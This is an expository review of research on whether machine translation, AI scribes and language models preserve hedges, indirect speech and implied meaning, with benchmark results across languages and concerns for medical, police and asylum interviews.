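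In one scene the patient says, "Well… yes, I think I do not hear that well," and then mentions a ringing in one ear. The interpreter leaves out the hedged complaint about hearing and passes on only the ringing. One AI scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said.

In another scene, the doctor asks about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding. The interpreter asks only about the red blood, and the patient says no. Both scribes recorded that the patient also denied black stools. A doctor reading the note might rule out stomach bleeding even though the patient was never asked about black stools.

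The August 2025 test of the scribes used only twenty scripted errors, too few for reliable percentages. The researchers didn't count lost hedges separately, so the hearing example shows only that a scribe can lose one.

Studies of transcription have a similar gap. *WER is Unaware* (2025) grades transcription errors in medical conversations by how much they could affect the patient, rather than just counting wrong words. A language model does the grading, with instructions to watch for changes to symptoms, medications, measurements and diagnoses. An error that turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain" goes into the most serious class. A missing "I think" changes none of these, so the model might well grade it as cosmetic. That would often be right, but a patient who only thinks he took his blood thinner this morning needs a different response from one who knows he did.

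### The American rule on machine translation

In the United States, section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act requires health services that receive federal money to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care. A 2024 regulation under that section requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language, which includes idioms.

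The regulation also forbids hospitals from relying on a child to interpret, except briefly in an emergency while they look for a qualified interpreter. Under that rule, Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend could have interpreted for the first few minutes, but the hospital would have had to find a qualified one.

In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and withdrew an earlier order on the language help federal agencies provide, but an executive order can't repeal section 1557. In May 2026 Singh and colleagues still described the law as generally forbidding hospitals to rely on AI translation alone. They added that consent, treatment decisions and discharge planning typically call for a certified human interpreter.

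The review requirement works for a discharge leaflet, which can wait an hour for a translator, but not for a phone that speaks Spanish aloud, because the patient hears each sentence before anyone can check it. Singh and colleagues propose that an interpreter monitor the conversation and step in when the stakes are high or the software's confidence is low. But the software can have high confidence in a wrong translation, as Google Translate did with the swollen head, so the interpreter would have to listen to everything. LingualAI costs three or four cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $7 to $11 for an interpreter by phone or video. Most of that saving would disappear unless one interpreter could safely follow several conversations at once, which none of these studies tested.

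## Whether language models understand what a speaker implies

To test understanding separately from translation, researchers give a language model a conversation, ask what one of the speakers meant, and compare the model's answers with people's.

Two early tests of this kind are now mostly of historical interest. PragMega uses very short stories with multiple-choice questions, and LUDWIG uses indirect replies that mean yes or no. In 2023 models trailed people on PragMega, especially on jokes, irony and remarks that openly break a conversational rule, but the gap has since largely closed. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PragReST* that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, scored 82% on PragMega and 83% on LUDWIG. After they trained it on questions it had written itself, it scored 86% and 86.5%, within a percentage point of the available human estimates.

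### English and Chinese conversations

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested whether such scores hold in another language and in longer conversations. They compiled 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Most are brief exchanges from LUDWIG, such as "Are you a morning person?" answered by "I'm more of a night owl." Another 165 per language are PragMega stories, which researchers wrote for testing. For the Chinese versions, they replaced names, idioms and cultural references so that models wouldn't fail just because of an odd translation.

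In one constructed test item, Dan accidentally trips Scott, who gets very angry, and Dan says, "Everybody's being wild." The correct answer is that Dan means it wasn't his fault, and the literal option is that all the boys were careless. A police summary that adopted the literal option would be faithful to Dan's words but would omit his denial.

The last 60 items per language are extended dialogue from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*, with shortened scenes and changed names. They cover humour, irony and conversational maxims, Grice's term for the expectations that people will be truthful, relevant and clear, and will say as much as is needed. A speaker can imply something by obviously breaking a maxim. For example, when a man asks his date where she lives and she says "I live on the moon", she implies that she won't tell him.

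The researchers tested eight models and asked ten native speakers of each language, all students, to answer the extended items. The table shows the percentage of those items answered correctly.

| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 66.5 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
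| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 85 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 47 | 43 | 30 | 33 | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 40 | 43 | 47 | 30 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 35 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 35 | 45 | 17 | 42 | 28 |
| Average of the models | 42 | 54 | 53 | 42 | 52 | 49 |

The models' average is far below the human scores, but it is a poor guide to the best systems because half of the models are small, with at most eight billion parameters. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the students on five of the six tasks and scored one point below them on the sixth. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than most of the others, did worse on Chinese jokes than random guessing among the five options.

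Across all the tasks, including the easier ones, the eight models averaged 67% in English and 64% in Chinese. Gemini scored 93% in both languages, and DeepSeek scored 81% in English and 86% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues found that models developed mainly in English lost about ten points on average in Chinese, while models developed in China gained three. Gemini lost less than one point, so the drop came mostly from the three Llama models.

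Every model did worse on the sitcom dialogue than on the constructed items for the same three phenomena. The average score fell from 65% to 50% in English and from 61% to 48% in Chinese. Even Gemini's score fell from 99% to 87% in English. Scores on two-line stories are therefore a poor guide to how models handle longer conversations, and police interviews are much longer than sitcom scenes.

The human baseline is rough. Only ten people per language took part, and they missed a third of the jokes, probably because the "correct" ending is the punchline from the script and a reader may find another ending funnier. Gemini may also have seen the scripts in training, which would help it most on those jokes.

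### Reading too literally

On most tasks, Cao and colleagues labelled the wrong answer options by type of error. In one sitcom item, Ben says that he relishes the thought of a stranger covering him with oil, meaning that he would hate a massage. A literal error would be to conclude that he wants one. An associative error is on the right topic but misses his point, for example that he thinks massage is an underrated profession. A non-sequitur is unrelated to what he meant. In a "wrong-pragmatic" error, the model infers an implied meaning, but the wrong one.

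On the constructed items, literal readings made up an average of 78.92% of the errors in English and 65.95% in Chinese across six tasks. How often a model reads a remark too literally also depends on how often it is wrong. All of Gemini's errors on the English constructed items were literal, for example, but it made only six errors in 375 answers.

Literal readings can make up a larger share of the errors on one task than on another, even when models choose the literal option less often on that task. In English, literal readings accounted for 95% of errors on indirect speech and 48% on humour. But the models made far more errors on humour, so they chose the literal option in 89 of 480 answers on humour and 61 of 480 on indirect speech.

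The models were also about as literal in Chinese as in English. Multiplying each task's share of literal errors by its total number of errors gives about 617 literal errors in 3,000 English answers (21%) and 597 in 3,000 Chinese answers (20%). Literal errors are a smaller share of the Chinese errors because the models made more mistakes of other kinds in Chinese.

People made literal errors too, but less often. Cao and colleagues can compare people and models only on the sitcom items, where literal readings formed a larger share of the models' errors on all three phenomena in both languages. The gap was widest for Chinese irony, at 76% for models against 15% for people, though the human figure is imprecise because it represents just three of twenty errors. For irony, the relative difference looks larger when literal readings are measured as a share of all answers. Models took the remark literally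 in 36% of their answers on Chinese irony and people in 1.5%. On English irony, the figures were 25% and 6.5%.

As a group, these models favour literal readings, but the bias is much less clear in Gemini, the strongest of them. Gemini made only 18 errors on the Chinese sitcom items, and few of them were literal.

The models may choose the literal option because it often repeats words from the remark. Asking a model to think step by step before answering slightly raised the share of its errors that were literal readings. Asking it to consider what the speaker thought, felt or wanted lowered that share and raised accuracy on the sitcom items by nearly five points on average. Gemini did slightly worse with either instruction. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning to make this comparison. On the constructed items, some of the literal errors were replaced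 by other wrong readings, so a model can avoid the literal reading without working out what the speaker meant.

Park and colleagues tried to teach models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. An officer who hears a neighbour say "I heard shouting" makes the same comparison. Most of the improvement seems to come from general practice on questions about implied meaning. Qwen3-14B scored 85.8% on PragMega after training with the comparison and 84.6% after the same training without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

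### Gains and losses under cross-examination

Grice assumed that people in a conversation are trying to help each other understand, but a witness facing the other side's lawyer has good reasons not to. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, therefore tested models on real cross-examinations from three American cases: the West Memphis Three murder trials, the O. J. Simpson trial and the trial of two Enron executives. The collection has 3,325 question-answer pairs. A journalist and two linguistics students annotated about 800 turns.

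An answer's gain is how much it helps the witness's side at that point in the questioning, and its loss is how much it harms that side. The annotators first decided what the witness had committed to, including anything implied. A helpful commitment counts as a gain of 1 and a neutral one as a gain of 0.5. A harmful commitment counts as a loss of 1, and a reply that doesn't address the question counts as a loss of 0.5.

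The score then changes with how the witness answers. A vague, irrelevant or implausible reply reduces the gain from a helpful answer and the loss from a harmful one. Witnesses who contradict themselves lose credit for what they gained earlier. A third score tracks the balance of gains and losses over the whole questioning.

Richard Ofshe, a defence expert on police coercion in the West Memphis case, was asked how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that in one case "a line of testimony" that his own would have supported was rejected. He did not say that a court had refused him, but a listener will take the answer as an admission that one had, and it counts as a loss.

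One model's written reasoning first called Ofshe's answer harmful, then cited his hedging and the context he gave, went back and forth, and settled on beneficial. The model had confused his attempt to limit the damage with the damage itself. In another case, a lawyer asked whether a woman's husband had pleaded guilty to certain sexual abuse charges. The witness said no, he had pleaded guilty to six counts of third-degree rape. The model took the witness to be correcting a suggestion that the husband hadn't pleaded guilty, although the question presupposed that he had.

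Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 in six pairs, each made up of an ordinary model and a version that reasons at length before answering. The models included GPT-4o mini paired with o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning off and on, and several sizes of Qwen and Llama.

The models were good at noticing when an answer was irrelevant, unclear or implausible, though such answers were rare, which makes high agreement with the annotators easy. They were bad at judging how much an answer helped or harmed the witness. Their scores had an average correlation with the annotators' of 0.23 for gains and 0.13 for losses, while the annotators' own scores correlated with each other at 0.65 and 0.66 on a shared cross-examination of about 150 turns. The models also agreed less with the annotators about whether a commitment helped, harmed or did neither (kappa 0.14) than the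 annotators did with each other (0.59).

Larger models' correlation with the annotators was higher by 0.16 for gains and 0.12 for losses. Reasoning lowered the correlation by 0.10 for losses, but its effect on gains, commitments and the running balance could be zero, so the paper's description of reasoning as largely harmful is a bit too strong. One reasoning model, o3-mini, improved. Several of the others were small models trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, so the result may not carry over to the reasoning models of late 2026.

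Models can also be too suspicious. In the example that opens *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she ever falsified an incident report, and she answers by mentioning a colleague who once "corrected" one. She implies that she didn't do it herself, which helps her. GPT-4o identified the answer as evasive and scored it as harmful to her. An asylum officer might make the same mistake with an applicant who answers indirectly out of politeness.

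The scoring system would have a similar problem outside a trial. It treats a hedge on a harmful answer as a way to limit the damage, which fairly describes a prepared expert like Ofshe, but the night watchman who says "I think" about the back door is probably just unsure. Zheng and colleagues state that they assume two sides with opposed goals, and that assumption doesn't fit most witnesses, let alone patients.

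### Politeness and refusal in particular cultures

Iranians practise *taarof*, a form of ritual politeness in which people offer, refuse and insist without always meaning it literally. A taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride, and the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 role-play scenarios, some where taarof is expected and some where it would be out of place, and uses them to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and a Persian version of Llama.

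When taarof, or Persian ritual politeness, was expected, the models responded appropriately 34% to 42% of the time. In groups of eleven people each, native Persian speakers did so 81.8% of the time, people of Iranian heritage 60%, and non-Iranians 42.3%, which is about as well as the models did. When the scenarios were in Persian instead of English, GPT-4o's score rose by 33 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's rose from 37% to 69%, so their English results understated their ability to handle taarof. This matters for interviews because caseworkers' tools often work from an English version of what was said.

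A standard classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's responses as polite, but only 42% of its responses fitted Persian expectations. Most of the scenarios test what to say. Only about a quarter test whether the model recognises someone else's taarof (Persian ritual politeness), which is the skill an interview needs. An Iranian applicant who is offered a break may decline the first time out of courtesy, and the record will show that she declined it.

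These models date from 2024, and newer ones have probably improved. *We Politely Insist* has no results for them, but *TARAZ* (2026) tests 15 models on Persian cultural knowledge, using short written answers instead of multiple choice. GPT-5 and Claude Opus did best on two of its three sets of questions, but all 15 models struggled with the third, on Iranian social norms.

Refusals can be indirect too. When researchers asked models in Farsi for help with something harmful, the models often explained themselves before refusing, or offered legal alternatives without saying no outright. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the model that judged these replies missed even explicit refusals unless they came at the beginning. These refusals came from language models, so they are not direct evidence of how Iranians refuse. But a driver asked for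 permission to search his car could also give his reasons before saying no, and a summary tool with this weakness might record no refusal.

Korean marks politeness in verb endings. The *haeyo* and *hapsyo* forms are both polite, but *hapsyo* is more formal. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of voice assistants for cars, reports that models acting as judges often confused the two. Their agreement with human judges on which form a sentence used was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple program that checks the endings. The models were misreading endings visible in the text rather than failing to infer a hidden meaning.

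Indirect requests are harder to check by rule. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture with a remark and asked what the speaker wanted. The remarks ranged from direct to indirect: "Can you open the window?", "I wish we had some fresh air" and "The air feels stuffy." Gemini 3 scored 93% in English and 88% in Korean, and GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%. In English, the two models together got every item right at the middle level of indirectness but only 70% at the most indirect level. A common error was to treat the remark as a plain description of the scene.

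Kim and colleagues did not test people on the items, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The test also has only 102 items, with few at each level. When the researchers swapped in unrelated pictures, Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English and 81% in Korean on the four-option items. It must have gotten most of the answers from the remark and the options alone.

The newest test with frontier models from several companies is about mockery. Hong, Ma and colleagues (*You Really Didn't Get That?*, 2026) collected indirect and playful comments from Chinese social media and wrote 4,735 questions about them with the help of eight models. The models averaged 68.7% on questions written by other models, while people scored 90.8% on a sample of 300. GPT-5.5 got 63% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 60%. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored highest at 81%.

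That ranking is odd enough to suggest that the scores partly measure something other than understanding. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 97% of the questions it wrote itself, 96% of those written by Qwen and only 31% of those written by Llama 4 Maverick, so the question writer's style clearly matters a lot. The comparison with people is still informative, since people found most of the questions answerable.

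One type of mistake in that study is directly relevant to interviews. A commenter mocked the news that a woman with Down syndrome had become a lawyer, and DeepSeek explained the comment as highlighting her achievement. Hong and colleagues describe this as sanitising. A model that sanitises a cruel remark on social media could also sanitise a threat that a witness reports or an insult in a victim's account of an assault. Calder and colleagues had warned that safeguards could soften profanity in police transcripts, but in the DeepSeek example the words stay the same and the explanation softens their meaning.

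### What the tests can show about testimony

A multiple-choice test includes the right answer among its options. A model reading a transcript has no options to choose from and has to notice for itself that a remark needs interpreting. A model that fails the test would probably also fail without the options, but a good score is weaker evidence that it would succeed without them. *We Politely Insist* and *TARAZ* avoid this problem by having models write their own replies.

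Most of these tests also reward looking for a hidden meaning. In a PragMega story, a boy says he has a terrible stomach-ache after his mother announces boiled sprouts for dinner. The correct answer is that he wants to avoid the sprouts, and "He is experiencing stomach pain" counts as a literal error. But an asylum applicant who says his stomach hurts may well have a stomach-ache. A model that always looked for a hidden meaning could do well on PragMega but be dangerous in an interview. Gohari Sadr and colleagues guard against this by including scenarios where taarof is out of place, and contrast pairs could do this more generally.

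Models may also have seen the test items during training. Newer models could have trained on the PragMega stories, which have been available since 2023, and the transcripts of the Simpson trial have been public for decades. Hong and colleagues searched one large public collection of training text for the comments they used and found no sign of large-scale copying, but the search could only detect exact matches. Gemini scored 95% on Cao and colleagues' newly adapted Chinese versions of the constructed items, which makes it less likely that it simply memorised the English answers.

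The tests are mostly in English, Chinese, Korean and Persian. None covers Pashto, Tamil or Pintupi, which people in the asylum and police cases spoke. Llama's results in Chinese suggest that a good English score may not transfer to other languages, and there is much less text in Pintupi than in Chinese.

The most capable models tested in 2026 were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek V4. None of the tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These newer models would probably do better on most of these items, since Gemini-3.5-Flash was far ahead of the older models in *PILAPS*.

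Higher scores on these tests still wouldn't show how well language models handle interviews, because almost none of the speakers are under pressure. The cross-examined witnesses come closest, but they had lawyers on their side and often time to prepare. None of the speakers is exhausted, afraid of being deported or saying "yes" to make an officer stop.

The correct answers for such a test would also be hard to write. Cao and colleagues know what Ben thinks of massages because he is a character in a script. To decide what the Spanish-speaking suspect meant by the "um-hum" that an officer took as a confession, the test's writers would have to rely on Filipović's reading of the transcript or on the suspect himself, who might have a reason to lie.

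## Whether hedges and indirectness survive machine translation

Checking whether a machine translation still hints, hedges or accuses the way the original did requires someone who knows both languages well. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) avoids this by translating 100 English sentences into 29 other languages and back, so that a judge only has to compare English with English.

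### A hundred sentences, out and back

Burkert and colleagues work for RWS, a translation company. Each model they tested translated a sentence into, say, Tamil, and then translated its own Tamil back into English in a separate request that didn't include the original. (The return trip can also hide a mistake made on the way out.)

The largest group, 26 of the 100 sentences, covers discourse pragmatics, which includes hedging, irony, indirect accusation, and keeping track of who said or did what. Of the rest, 15 contain idioms or other fixed phrases, 14 rely on something unstated such as an allusion, 14 have complicated syntax, 13 include a word with several senses, and 12 depend on an exact detail such as a date or a family relationship. The remaining six are plain controls, like "The children played in the yard until dinner was ready."

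Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored every returned sentence from 1 to 5. For all but the controls, they were also given a note of the meaning that should have survived. As a check, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips in the same way. The two panels' average scores correlated at 0.78, and the models' scores agreed with one another more closely than the linguists' did. The models were harsher by 0.21 points on average.

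One published example begins "I'm not saying he lied, but the figures he presented don't quite match" and goes on to mention the source documents. The speaker raises the suspicion that the man lied but can later deny having done so. By adding "but", the speaker signals that "I'm not saying he lied" should not be taken at face value.

Burkert and colleagues would give full marks to "I'm not formally accusing him of lying, but the figures don't match the documents" and a 3 to "I'm not saying he lied; the figures just don't match." The second version keeps the denial and the mismatch, but with "just" in place of "but", the speaker seems to be clearing the man of anything worse than a mistake. If an accountant said the first version about a colleague, a detective would want to talk to the colleague, but might not bother after reading the second.

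Even the full-marks version loses a hedge, turning "don't quite match" into "don't match". The judges are told to ignore changes of wording if the key meaning survives. That is reasonable for a test of general translation, but in a witness statement a barrister might ask about the word "quite". A good M-GATE score therefore doesn't mean that every hedge survived.

### What got lost

The discourse pragmatics sentences averaged 0.63 across all the models, on a scale from 0 (the meaning disappeared) to 1 (it survived in full). Only the sentences with unstated content did worse, at 0.62. On the judges' original scale, 0.63 is about 3.5, halfway between losing a substantial part of the meaning and losing a minor nuance. But the plain control sentences averaged only 0.79, so a large part of the loss has nothing to do with pragmatics, because weak models have trouble translating any sentence into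 Fijian and back.

The 0.63 also covers more than hedging. While looking for harder sentences, Burkert and colleagues tested 133 new ones on a frontier model in seven languages. The model had the most consistent trouble with sentences about two people of the same gender, where a reader can only work out the pronouns by thinking about the situation. The events came back without the people responsible for them, much as "she dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed". They tried 15 sentences of this type and added the hardest of the 133 to the test, so such sentences could make up more than half of the pragmatics group.

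In interviews, unclear pronouns are at least as worrying as lost hedges. A witness to a fight between two men will use "he" for both, and the statement is of little use if nobody can tell who threw the first punch.

In the same trial run, nearly all idioms, numbers, dates and modal words (such as "may" and "must", which mark how sure or how obliged someone is) came through intact. The strongest models therefore seem to convey doubt well when the speaker states it in a word, and to do worse when the listener has to infer who or what the speaker means.

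### Models and languages

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models between March and July 2026, before GPT-6. The table shows results for a few of those models on the 50 hardest sentences, not all of which test pragmatics.

| Model | All 29 languages | Maltese | Tigrinya | Quechua | Fijian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
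| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (high reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The choice of model matters a lot for some languages. Tigrinya is the first language of many asylum applicants from Eritrea, and GPT-4o lost nearly everything in it, while Claude Fable 5 did about as well as the average model does in French. The Home Office's summary tool runs on GPT-4o but works from English transcripts, so the Tigrinya score doesn't apply to it. However, an agency that already had GPT-4o might use it for translation too.

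Letting a model reason before it answers raised its translation score in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average. But reasoning takes time, and an officer at the roadside may not want to wait.

A language's score depends heavily on how much of it is on the web. Burkert and colleagues compared each language's average score with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found a correlation of 0.86. German, with about 6% of the pages, scored 0.88. Fijian, with 0.0001%, scored 0.29, and Quechua and Guarani scored almost as low. The correlation is still 0.84 without the Indo-European languages, so the pattern isn't just due to European languages resembling English.

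Maltese is an exception. It averaged 0.74 despite its tiny share of the web, probably because it is an official language of the European Union and professionals translate a great deal into it. Careful translation can apparently make up for a shortage of web pages.

The gap between the best-supported and least-supported languages is closing. In the ten least-supported languages, average scores rose from 0.33 for the earliest models tested to 0.51 for the latest, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores in the ten best-supported languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, but they had little room to improve.

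M-GATE also tests whether models can judge if a sentence in a given language contains a grammatical mistake. On sentences that linguists wrote to fool models, the best models scored 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On ordinary mistakes, five models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. A model used to proofread machine translations is therefore likely to catch the common errors and miss some of the subtle ones.

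### Who is missing

Burkert and colleagues wanted answers that nobody could dispute, so they chose languages with a widely accepted standard form, an authority that sets the rules, one settled spelling system and limited variation between dialects. They acknowledge that these criteria favour languages with institutional support. The criteria exclude Kurdish, which has two competing standards (Kurmanji and Sorani) and two alphabets. Many asylum seekers from Iraq, Iran and Turkey speak Kurdish.

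Arabic is included only as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and official documents. People from Sudan or Syria don't speak it at home, and they probably won't in an interview about a traumatic event. The emergency call centre that Court and colleagues visited had the same problem with text messages.

M-GATE includes Tamil, Spanish, Albanian and Tigrinya, but not Pashto, Dari, Somali or any Aboriginal language. Including a language also doesn't ensure coverage of its regional forms. A model could do very well on standard Spanish and still mistranslate *jefe* when a Mexican woman uses it to mean her father, or *intoxicado* as a Cuban family uses it.

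Another gap is that every sentence starts in English. In most of the documented cases, the speaker started in another language, and the trouble came from something English doesn't mark. Sentences that start in English can't test how the Spanish "se me cayó" is translated, for example. A round trip would also miss the confusion over the Tamil words for older and younger brothers, because both come back as "brother".

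### Conversation without English

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) had ten systems translate film and television subtitles between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, without English. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 16 yes-or-no questions for each of the 5,624 items and later used them to mark the translations. Some questions ask whether the facts are right. Others ask whether the translation still does what the speaker was doing, such as apologising or refusing, in a suitable tone. The rest ask whether it suits the relationship between the two people, including the politeness forms that Korean requires.

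The table shows the average percentage of each kind of check that the ten systems passed.

| Translating into | Facts | Purpose and tone | Politeness and social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 70 | 57 | 51 |
| Bengali | 85 | 72 | 68 |
| Indonesian | 84 | 75 | 66 |
| Korean | 83 | 67 | 56 |

Every system declined in the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing 90% of the checks, and the researchers found no sign that it favoured its own translations when marking. The systems did worst when translating out of Bengali, the direction that produces the record in an interview, scoring more than ten points below their own averages.

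The real decline is probably smaller than the table suggests. Native speakers who marked a sample gave higher scores than Gemini, and adjusting for this raises the overall Korean score from 61% to 80%, with most of the correction in the second and third columns. However, they saw only the translation, so they could not tell when a hedge such as "I think" had been left out.

In one example, an Indonesian speaker consoles someone by saying that nobody can change the past. Google Translate's Korean version is accurate but cold, and it passed 2 of 23 checks. That score seems harsh for an accurate translation, and it suggests that one fault can make a translation fail many checks. Still, a nurse who spoke that coldly would not comfort a patient much.

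Haznitrama and Oh also tried four sets of instructions on the harder lines with seven of the systems. The systems passed 36% of the checks when told to translate literally, 40% when given a description of the situation, 49% when given a brief on the purpose, audience and tone, and 51% when the brief was combined with notes on the two cultures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained far more than the others, rising from 40% to 75%.

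The literal instruction resembles the Home Office's rule that interpreters should stay as close to verbatim as English allows, but its results don't show that the rule is a bad one, even for machines. The best-scoring instructions encourage the model to translate liberally and spell out what the speaker left implicit. A model that did this with the neighbour's "I heard shouting" could add a claim she never made. The instructions do require any added explanation to go in brackets, which is close to what Luna Filipović recommends for human interpreters. The notes on the two cultures were also used to write the checklists, so the last small gain could partly come from telling the model what the marker was looking for.

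In a separate test with six-turn conversations, three setups based on language models passed between 92% and 94% of the checks, and their scores didn't fall as the conversations went on. This is mildly reassuring about whether errors build up, but six turns is very short for an interview, and the checklists for these conversations were also easier.

Film dialogue includes characters who are angry, frightened or lying, which makes it closer to an interview than most test material. But the lines are scripted, and many of the subtitles are translations from a third language. Haznitrama and Oh also filtered out lines with swearing, insults and slurs, so their results don't show whether models soften obscene threats.

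### Politeness forms, dropped subjects and sources of knowledge

Studies of particular features are fewer and mostly older. *M-GATE* found that models lose track of who did what. This can easily happen with Japanese because speakers often leave out the subject and object. Asked about a fight, a man may say "Nagutta", which means only that somebody hit somebody. A translator into English has to choose between "I hit him" and "He hit me". *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese-English translation, describes swapped roles and wrong pronouns as common errors when translating into English, but bases this on earlier research rather than on measurements of today's models.

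English also lacks the verb forms that show respect in Hindi and Bengali, so a model translating into those languages has to choose a level of respect for each person. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) compares models with Wikipedia, where Hindi articles use respectful forms for 86.6% of people. GPT-4o used them in 56.1% of cases when it translated into Hindi with the person's name included. The models' choices were inconsistent when the name was missing. An applicant who hears an official's question about her dead father in the form used for children may well think the official is being rude.

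Softening phrases can also be translated too literally. Japanese speakers may introduce a request with a phrase that means "Although I am still inexperienced". *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) examines how a model handled such politeness in 15 Japanese translations of five English emails, a very small sample. In an email, readers would recognize the phrase as politeness, but if a driver used it while explaining a crash, a literal English translation would sound like an admission.

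Some languages mark in the verb how the speaker knows something, using what linguists call evidentials. The Korean "biga odeora" means that it was raining and that the speaker noticed it themselves, but the plain English "It was raining" leaves out the second part. This could matter a great deal in asylum interviews, where officials care whether the applicant saw soldiers or heard about them from a neighbour. Haznitrama and Oh gave extra weight to lines with this Korean ending when choosing difficult material, but their overall scores don't separate results for this ending from the rest.

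### Speech in Warsaw, June 2025

The tests so far used written text. For *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (2026), Korybski, Figiel and colleagues set up a live event at the University of Warsaw in June 2025, where people and machines interpreted at the same time. A bilingual academic gave a 40-minute talk in English on a Japanese theme, with an introduction and audience questions in Polish. Two EU-accredited interpreters worked alongside two final-year master's students and two commercial speech-to-speech systems, whose makers asked to stay anonymous.

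Two evaluators then marked omissions, additions, substitutions and grammatical errors in three samples.

| Sample | Accredited interpreters | Students | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish to English, 899 words | 5 | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| English to Polish, 667 words | 4 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Polish to English, 507 words | 2 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 11 | 27 | 53 | 51 |

The systems made about 25 errors per 1,000 words, and the accredited interpreters made about five. Korybski and colleagues add that a higher proportion of the systems' errors were major and distorted the meaning, but give no figure. The samples are short and come from one event in one language pair.

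One error involves a hedge. The speaker called the film *Sayonara* "równie znanym" ("equally well known") and put "wydaje mi się" ("I think", literally "it seems to me") in front. The accredited interpreters said "equally known, I think". Both machines attached "to me" to the wrong idea, which turned a cautious remark about the film's fame into one about the speaker's own memory. One output was that the film "seems equally familiar to me".

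That mistake hardly matters in a talk about films. But if a Polish witness told police that a man is, "wydaje mi się" ("it seems to me"), well known in the area, and the software made the same mistake, the officer would read that the man seems familiar to the witness, which sounds like the beginning of an identification. Korybski and colleagues suggest that an interpreter could have left the phrase out with little harm, as the students did. They are right about a lecture, but the same advice would be wrong for a witness statement.

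In another mistranslated passage, the speaker began to quote a claim about America, said "sorry", and then gave the correct quotation, which was about the Pacific. One system translated this into Polish as "America is sorry", followed by a request to sail round the Pacific. The other produced only the word "one". People under questioning often correct themselves, and it is dangerous to translate "sorry" as remorse when it only means "let me start again".

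The accredited interpreters waited a moment after the false start and gave only the finished sentence. Korybski and colleagues count this as good editing, and they found ten times as much of it from the interpreters as from the machines. A conference audience would welcome such editing, but a court might want to know that the witness began with a different name.

### Which documented errors current models make

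The table sets the errors from the documented cases beside what these tests have found.

| Error | Who or what made it | Evidence on machines |
|---|---|---|
| An accident told as a deliberate act ("se me cayó") | A relative interpreting for police | Not tested in these studies |
| "It could have been me" as "I could have done it" | Google Translate | One example, not repeated with a newer model |
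| "Search the car" as "look for the car" | Google Translate in 2017; a trooper in Illinois | Older software only |
| "Mi jefe" as "my boss" | An unnamed translation app | One reported case |
| "Intoxicado" as "intoxicated" | People at a hospital in 1980 | Two older tools in 2017, given the word alone |
| A hedge lost or attached to the wrong idea | Court and police interpreters | Two speech systems in 2025; language models that rewrite English text |
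| An indirect accusation flattened | Burkert and colleagues' constructed example | Losses common in 2026 models on sentences of this general kind |
| The wrong person credited with an act | A translation tool that changed "I" to "we" | Actors lost in translation by 2026 frontier models |
| A polite "yes" or an "um-hum" taken as agreement | Police officers | Not tested in these studies |

The only police interviews in these translation tests were Esposito's two transcripts, and none of the tests used asylum interviews. The comparisons of translation apps with medical interpreters used medical speech but didn't score hedges separately.

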